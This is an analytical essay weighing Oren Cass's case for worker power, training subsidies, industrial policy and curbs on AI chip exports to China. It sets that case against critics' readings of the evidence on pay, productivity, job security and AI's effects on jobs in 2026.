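Cass wants workers to influence which technology a firm adopts and how it divides the proceeds. He argues that companies that develop workplace tools have a stronger reason to consider the people who will use them when those workers have power. He imagines a self-driving truck whose former driver spends part of the day overseeing a fleet from a control centre and part of it unloading, earns far more and gets home for dinner. A driver who keeps the job may well be better off, but a person who oversees five trucks replaces several drivers unless freight grows just as fast, so a drivers' union has a reason to resist.

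Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, which represents many truck drivers, told Cass that workers should have a part in the discussion and a guaranteed gain from new technology in return for supporting it. Manley explains why such bargains are rare. American law at best lets a union bargain with one company at a time, while a new tool usually spreads through a whole industry. A company that agrees to share the gains fears that its rivals will undercut it, so it avoids bargaining over technology, and many unions become reflexively hostile to it. Unions also represent fewer than 6% of private-sector workers, down from about 35% in 1954.

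Critics of unions often point to the docks. Griswold acknowledges that dockworkers strongly resisted the shipping container in the 1950s, and says they accepted it once they saw the opportunities it would create. He doesn't mention that West Coast employers won them over with a 1960 agreement, which protected registered dockworkers from layoffs and paid for early retirement in exchange for the union giving up restrictive work rules. This history supports Cass better than Griswold's version does, because the workers used their power to get a share of the gains and the ports still adopted the container. But the agreement did not protect the people whom the ports would no longer need to hire. Unions also don't always accept such terms. In 2024, dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts went on strike partly to keep automation out of the ports.

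Manley looks for forms of worker power that don't require Congress to overhaul labour law. One is the works council, an elected committee that discusses schedules, training and new equipment with management. Federal law bars employers from funding worker organisations, but the 2024 bill that Vance sponsored with Marco Rubio would have exempted works councils. Unions have sometimes fought such schemes because they feared being replaced. Manley admits that, as a Machinists Union leader, he once drew up a dozen unreasonable demands to sink workplace participation schemes, until an executive accepted them all.

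Griswold, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno and several liberal senators also support worker seats on company boards. According to Manley, research on Germany and Scandinavia suggests that these seats do not raise pay or output but do increase business investment. Worker directors may therefore discourage the short-term cost-cutting that Cass blames on financialization.

Jack Moriarty argues for employee ownership in "Don't Rage Against the Machines—Own Them", his piece in the collection. If a machine raises a firm's profits but not its wages, workers who own shares in the firm still gain. But their savings and their jobs then depend on the same company.

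### Paying employers to train

Cass would have the government subsidise employers directly when they take on inexperienced workers and put them on promising career paths. A firm may hesitate to train people who could then leave, and a subsidy covers part of that risk. By making trained workers easier to get, it also gives firms more reason to buy equipment that needs them.

Manley recommends the American Workforce Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced and Vance co-sponsored. It would pay up to $9,000 for each trainee, plus $1,000 for each one the employer hires afterwards. The jobs must pay at least 80% of the local median household income, which would stop firms from using the money to fill low-wage jobs. Some of the money would still go to firms that would have trained people anyway. American Compass has since called for mandatory vocational education in high schools.

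### Who built Silicon Valley

Cass also wants industrial policy to support the development and deployment of new technology. Wells King made the historical case for this in "Myth-Busting Silicon Valley", which American Compass published in late 2022, a year before the manifesto. He attacks the story that geniuses in garages invent new technologies, take enormous risks and keep only a small part of the reward. Andreessen makes the same claim about the reward when he puts the innovators' share at 2%. King also criticises Katherine Boyle of Andreessen's firm, who wrote that it is "easier to solve critical national problems through startups".

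King gives his evidence in American Compass' *The indispensable and effective role of public policy*. The government's research agency ARPA funded 70% of American computer research in the early 1960s, and later paid for work on the mouse, windows and the first internet protocols. From 1958, a Small Business Administration matching programme put in two dollars for every dollar of venture capital. Silicon Valley got its name because the Air Force preferred silicon transistors to the standard germanium ones.

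Andreessen and Pethokoukis can accept much of this, since both see a place for basic research, but King thinks officials must also choose promising technologies, coordinate the researchers and buy the first products. Early integrated circuits had no consumer market to provide the price signals that Andreessen relies on. NASA and the Air Force bought the circuits for spacecraft and missiles, and NASA alone made up 60% of the market in the 1960s. Those orders let manufacturers produce chips in large numbers before ordinary customers had any use for them. Andreessen's own career is another example, because he co-wrote Mosaic at a federally funded supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois.

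King's figures show a partnership more than a government invention, since federal money paid for about a quarter of Bell Laboratories' research on the transistor. King also concentrates on successes, so he can't show how often officials choose well. The main disappointment he describes is the flat-panel display. The military and ARPA supported the research, but the factories went to East Asia. King attributes this to a lack of government support for domestic production, but a sceptic could conclude that officials had backed an industry in which American firms saw no profit.

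Free-market critics doubt that officials know enough to direct investment. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) endorses the economist Joshua Gans's criticism of a plan by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson to steer AI towards uses that help workers. The paper argues that technology's effects on jobs are unpredictable and depend on millions of business decisions. Some of Cass's own contributors agree. Manley notes that the internet at first helped travel agents and later eliminated most of their jobs. Clark doubts that AI companies can aim their systems at particular parts of the economy, because users can adapt them to almost any task.

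American Compass' *Responsive Politics* replies that prices leave out things people care about, such as strong families and jobs spread across the country, so politics has to set those priorities. That is a good answer about goals, but knowing that people want jobs in Ohio doesn't tell an official which machine to subsidise there. King's history provides a better answer, because it shows that the Air Force didn't have to forecast the market for chips when it knew what its own missiles needed. But officials don't have that kind of knowledge about which AI tools will improve an office job.

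Most of Cass's other remedies require less of officials, because they change the cost of labour or imports and let firms choose their own machines. Smith's assessment of the Biden years supports that approach. He found that subsidies that nudged private firms led to a boom in factory construction, while projects with more direct government involvement, such as car chargers and rural broadband, built nothing.

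### AI and chip exports

Cass does not propose to slow the use of AI in the United States. In the 2025 discussion, he asked whether regulation should ever slow it. Clark feared a thicket of rules like the one around nuclear power, and Sigelman said delay would put American firms at a disadvantage to foreign ones. Cass then turned the conversation from regulation to worker power.

Cass takes a much harder line on selling AI chips to China. On 13 January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). In *Trump’s reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder*, Cass argued that the existing controls were working. He wrote that since October 2022 the American share of AI computing power had risen from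 51% to 74%, while China's had fallen from 33% to 14%. The controls probably contributed, but American companies were also building data centres rapidly, which would have raised the American share anyway.

American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a complete ban on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by American Compass and YouGov, 58% wanted to prohibit all AI chip sales to China, though 66% also wanted President Trump to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation. American Compass says it later joined Heritage Action and other conservatives in urging House leaders to add safeguards to the annual defence bill.

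The proposed ban rests on the same reasoning as Cass's tariffs, that a company's most profitable choice may weaken the country. It also has a similar drawback, because Smith's point about scale applies to chipmakers too. Sales to China would help American firms pay for their next designs, and the ban would prevent those sales.

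## What the evidence says about pay, productivity and AI

Cass's remedies make sense only if growth has failed to reach many American workers. Andreessen argues that growth does reach workers, citing record jobs and wages in 2019, but his claim was about the whole world. Rapid growth in Asia could produce a global record even if pay in Ohio didn't rise. Cass asks the narrower question of whether an ordinary American wage can still support a family.

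### Can one wage support a family?

The figures of 40 and 62 weeks' pay come from Cass's Cost-of-Thriving Index. In American Compass' *Tracking the catastrophic erosion of middle-class life in America* (2023), he adds up what a family of four would spend in a year on five things, then divides the total by the median weekly pay of men aged 25 or older who work full time. For housing, he uses the rent on a three-bedroom home in Raleigh, North Carolina, where rents are close to the national median. For college, he uses half of one year's cost at a public university, the amount parents would have to save each year for 16 years to send two children.

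| | Cost in 1985 | Weeks of pay | Cost in 2022 | Weeks of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | $4,550 | 10.3 | $13,667 | 11.2 |
| Housing | $5,560 | 12.6 | $18,204 | 14.9 |
| Health insurance | $2,152 | 4.9 | $22,463 | 18.4 |
| Car | $3,484 | 7.9 | $10,729 | 8.8 |
| College | $1,841 | 4.2 | $10,669 | 8.8 |
| Total (before rounding) | $17,586 | 39.7 | $75,732 | 62.1 |

Health insurance accounts for almost 14 of the 22 extra weeks and college for nearly 5, while food, rent and the car together add about 4. Most of the increase comes from two of the industries where Andreessen says regulation has driven up prices, so he could cite the index in support of his own argument. The health figure is also the least reliable. Employers usually pay most of a family premium, but Cass counts the whole premium as a cost and doesn't count the employer's share as part of the worker's pay.

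Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and Jeremy Horpedahl, an economist at the University of Central Arkansas, recalculated the index in *The Cost of Thriving Has Fallen* (AEI, 2023). After correcting the costs of health insurance, college and housing, they found an increase of about 10 weeks since 1985, not 22. When they allowed for better cars and medical care, the increase shrank to less than 4 weeks. When they also counted federal taxes, the cost had fallen since 1985, mainly because the child tax credit had turned this kind of family from a net taxpayer into a net recipient. In *The American Family Is Thriving* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023), Horpedahl gave a corrected figure of 42 weeks for 2022.

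Winship and Horpedahl also reject Cass's method. His figures imply that a typical man's pay lost 36% of its purchasing power between 1985 and 2022. They say that with an ordinary inflation adjustment, it gained 19% before tax, or less than half a percent a year, and 34% after tax. The size of the gain depends on the price index used. American Compass finds a pre-tax gain of only about 1% using the Consumer Price Index.

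Cass had faced similar objections since the first version of the index. When he published a reply in March 2020, Boudreaux welcomed it in Cafe Hayek's *On Oren Cass's Response to (Some of) His Critics* (2020) but noted that it ignored Winship, the most thorough critic. Cass gave a fuller defence when he presented the 2023 edition at AEI, in remarks that American Compass published. He said the index supplements inflation figures and doesn't replace them, and he showed a slide with his signed statement that material living standards are up.

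Cass argues that families can't buy the old, cheaper versions of things. Official statistics showed no rise in the price of a new car between 1996 and 2018, because the cars had improved by as much as their prices had risen. But the sticker price of a Dodge Caravan minivan rose by about $8,000, and a family that needed a minivan had to pay it. Everyone likewise pays, through health premiums, for new treatments that very few people will need.

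This is a real burden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Cost of Thriving Index*, agrees that it is worth measuring what a typical man needs to support a typical family, and says Winship misses why. Cass's index shows that one wage no longer keeps up with a standard that two-income households now largely set. But because Cass lets that standard rise along with what other families have, the index can't show that anyone has become poorer. The trend remains even with a second income. On Cass's figures, a man and a woman who both earned the median needed about 24 weeks of joint pay to meet the standard in 1985 and 34 weeks in 2022, before paying for childcare.

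The two sides disagree on principle about the tax credit. Winship and Horpedahl correctly count it as income. Cass wants a wage that can support a family without government help, and more generous credits don't bring that any closer.

The two methods still give opposite answers. In *Are Americans Thriving Under Trump?* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026), Horpedahl calculated that the index reached 65 weeks in 2025, although men's inflation-adjusted earnings were about 4% higher than in 2019 or 2022. The results also depend on the starting year. In *Young Men's Earnings over the Long Run* (AEI, 2026), Winship reported that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 29 rose 24% between 1973 and 2024, but 42% between 1989 and 2024. These figures imply that young men's median earnings fell by about an eighth between 1973 and 1989 and took years to recover.

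### How many jobs are secure?

Cass's other measure is job quality. In August 2023, American Compass and YouGov surveyed 1,000 people who worked at least 20 hours a week. *New data on job quality and worker views on unions* (American Compass, 2023) reports that 40% of them had secure jobs, meaning jobs that paid at least $40,000 a year and came with health insurance, paid time off, and predictable earnings and schedules. The share was 55% among graduates and 30% among everyone else.

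Winship argued in AEI's *Do 60 Percent Of American Workers Have Insecure Jobs?* (2023) that the result depends heavily on the definition. The pay threshold alone ruled out 31% of workers. To measure predictable earnings, the survey asked people how confident they were in their ability to estimate next year's pay, so some may have been rating their forecasting skill rather than how predictable their pay was. Almost everyone (96%) passed the test on schedules. Using government data, Winship then counted workers as secure if their family had employer health insurance and either the worker earned $40,000 or the family earned $80,000. By that measure, 64% were secure.

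Winship had no data on paid leave, and including it would lower his figure. He also measures the security of families more than the security of jobs. A cashier who earns $20,000 counts as secure if her husband earns $60,000 and has good insurance, even though her own job is no better than it was before she married.

The Upjohn Institute's *Less than half of U.S. workers have a quality job* (2025) reports a much larger survey, of more than 18,000 workers, which also found that about four in ten had good jobs. The survey's definition of a good job included safety, respect and a say in decisions, among other things, so the similar result doesn't confirm Cass's number. A figure for one year also can't show whether growth has made jobs better or worse, which is what Cass and Andreessen disagree about.

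### Does pay follow productivity?

Cass blames weak pay partly on too little technology. In his American Compass essay, he writes that productivity has fallen for a decade in manufacturing and for 50 years in construction. Germany, Sweden, Japan and Korea use robots at far higher rates than the United States, and China now installs half of the world's industrial robots. If robots were replacing American factory workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising fast. This is a good answer to people who blame automation for the present state of manufacturing, but it doesn't explain the period from 2000 to 2010, when most of the factory job losses came and manufacturing productivity was still rising.

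In the American Compass discussion of AI, Griswold said that firms invest in productivity only under pressure, such as from a tight labour market, because they can often make money without investing. Clark pointed to cost, saying that a firm can try new software cheaply but may have to tear out a working production line to install robots.

The more technical dispute is about a well-known chart in which productivity climbs steeply while pay barely moves. American Compass and the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the unions, have published versions of it. Winship objects that these charts compare the whole economy's productivity with the pay of only production and non-supervisory workers. When he uses the average pay of all workers, including high earners, pay follows productivity closely.

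Suppose five people each produce and earn $50,000, and then one of them triples her output and her pay. Average output and average pay both rise by 40%, to $70,000, but the median worker still earns $50,000. In his reply, published by American Compass, Cass says that nobody had disputed the link between the averages, and that Winship's data show the median worker falling behind. He also cites Michael Strain, who treats the median wage as a natural measure of whether a typical worker benefits in his 2019 paper *The Link Between Pay and Productivity Is Strong*.

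Winship's paper partly supports Andreessen, though Cass presents it as a surrender. Winship thinks median pay lagged because the median worker's productivity lagged. Output per hour grew faster in industries with more educated workers, while many men moved from factories into services, where machines help less. If Winship is right, pay rose where productivity rose, much as Andreessen's wage theory predicts. Cass gives the same explanation for inequality in his 2025 essay.

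Cass quotes Winship's finding that when a firm becomes more productive, all its employees get raises, though the best-paid get the largest. This fits Cass's view better than Andreessen's. Under Andreessen's theory, competition between employers sets the wage, so a receptionist at a booming company should earn the same as an equally good one at the struggling company next door. If she earns more, her employer is probably sharing some of its profit, and workers can bargain over how much it shares. Winship also accepts that social norms and worker power affected pay in the mid-twentieth century.

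That period is the best precedent for what Cass wants. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) notes that American productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, and most people's wages rose rapidly. He credits mostly unions for how widely the gains were shared. But strong unions and fast growth coincided, so the American record alone can't show how much each contributed.

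### Why Cass expected AI to change little

In September 2025 Cass wrote that AI was delivering "froth without impact", and that assuming it had no effect on anything would produce the most accurate predictions. Unemployment was rising most slowly in the jobs most exposed to AI. Productivity in mid-2025 was exactly where the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in early 2020, before ChatGPT was released. The match may be partly luck, since the forecasters hadn't foreseen the pandemic either.

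Cass gives four reasons why technology changes work slowly. First, people overrate new inventions and take old ones for granted. According to the economic historian Robert Gordon, American output per person has never grown by more than 2.5% a year for long, even with electricity, cars and computers. Second, new technology takes time to install. Fifty years after Edison first lit a bulb from a generator, fewer than one American farm in ten had electricity. Third, most jobs combine many tasks, and a machine can do only some of them. Fourth, machines create new work, as in his example of the truck driver who becomes a fleet supervisor.

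Clark disagreed about the speed, telling Cass that AI had spread as far in two years as the internet had in five because it reaches people through phones and computers they already own. Farmers had to wait for power lines to get electricity, while an office can start using a chatbot the same day. Although Clark helps run a company that sells AI, he acknowledged that large firms take years to change how they spend money and organise work, so the gains go first to a few aggressive companies. He feared that these could become "apex predators" that put slower rivals out of business.

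When Clark discussed taxing automation, he raised an extreme case in which a dollar spent on AI brings in $100, and he said many AI researchers expect this. If a dollar brings in only $5, and many people have to work to produce that return, he thought the economy would stay fairly normal and perhaps move a little faster.

Cass's main example of a job with many tasks was programming. He cited a 2025 study by the evaluation group METR, which found that AI tended to make programmers slower. That result is out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models can now complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. The limit was about an hour in March 2025, and METR finds that it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

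Programmers' output has risen as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. A weaker form of Cass's general point still holds, because somebody has to check the code and decide what to build, and customers don't pay for proposed changes.

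Cass also relies on arithmetic. At 1.5% annual productivity growth, the same workers double their output in 47 years. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that AI might add between a quarter and half a percentage point a year, and at 1.8% the doubling takes 39 years. Cass calculates that halving the labour needed over 25 years requires growth of 2.8% a year, slightly below Baker's figure for the postwar boom. Halving it in ten years would require 7.2% a year, which is outside American experience.

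The calculation shows that a large change in the total amount of labour can be bearable if it comes slowly. But a few occupations can change suddenly even when the average changes slowly. Suppose that, over five years, AI halves the labour needed in occupations that employ a tenth of all workers. That would add only about one percentage point a year to national productivity growth, yet one worker in 20 would have to find other work. Cass made a similar point about globalisation in his discussion with Clark, when he said that people who can't adapt quickly may suffer badly from a change that is efficient overall.

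### Jobs and pay in 2026

Young workers are the most likely exception to Cass's forecast. He knew of a Stanford paper that linked AI to fewer entry-level programming jobs, but he thought new graduates' troubles had started at least five years earlier and had more to do with colleges than with AI. The Stanford researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, combined payroll records with measures of each occupation's exposure to AI, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

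The Banque de France found a similar pattern in France (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, though total headcount has not discernibly fallen. In Canada, however, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). A weak economy could produce some of the same pattern, because firms that want to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

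Sigelman had expected something like this. He told Cass that AI was automating routine professional tasks just as the supply of graduates kept growing, and that employers already preferred experienced people. In a16z's essay on the "job apocalypse", David George argues that the alarmists assume a fixed amount of work, an error economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. This rebuts the claim that AI must leave less work for people overall. But the total can grow while employers hire fewer beginners, in which case fewer people gain the experience employers want.

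Other evidence is more encouraging. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* describes research by Johnston and Makridis (2026), who compared the same industries across different states. Where an industry's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher. Output per worker therefore rose while firms employed more people, which is the combination Cass hopes for. The comparison is weaker evidence that AI caused the growth, since a state that attracts many programmers may be growing for other reasons.

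US productivity has grown somewhat faster than the 1.5% in Cass's example. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*. That was the low end of the range for growth over the previous two years. At that rate, output per hour would double in about 33 years. The rate is still far below the 10% that Cass accepts as a possible threat to workers.

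Workers have received a shrinking share of the gain. The International Business Times (December 2026) reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and that 2026 may become the first year since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half. When labour's share falls, average pay is growing more slowly than output, so even the link between average pay and average productivity, on which Cass and Winship agreed, has weakened.

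This fits Cass's warning about growth without worker power better than Andreessen's wage theory, but AI isn't necessarily the cause. Labour's share of income had been falling since about 2000. In mid-2026, EPI's *Trump's war in Iran has wiped out 1.5 years of wage growth* reported that average real hourly pay was no higher than in January 2025, and attributed this to energy prices. Higher oil prices reduce what wages can buy and raise oil companies' profits, regardless of productivity.

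In February 2026, Cass told the Carnegie Endowment that AI would have dramatic effects throughout the economy, which was more than he had conceded in September. He still expected change to be slow, because companies take a long time to install such technology and get value from it. He thought AI looked better for blue-collar workers than for highly paid knowledge workers, and he again said that policy on trade, immigration and labour would decide who gained.

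Many specialists also expected slow change. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from spring 2026, about 80% of economists and about 80% of AI experts thought the world would look much the same at the end of 2030 as in 2026 (Pethokoukis 2026, *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*). They answered months before METR published its November results.
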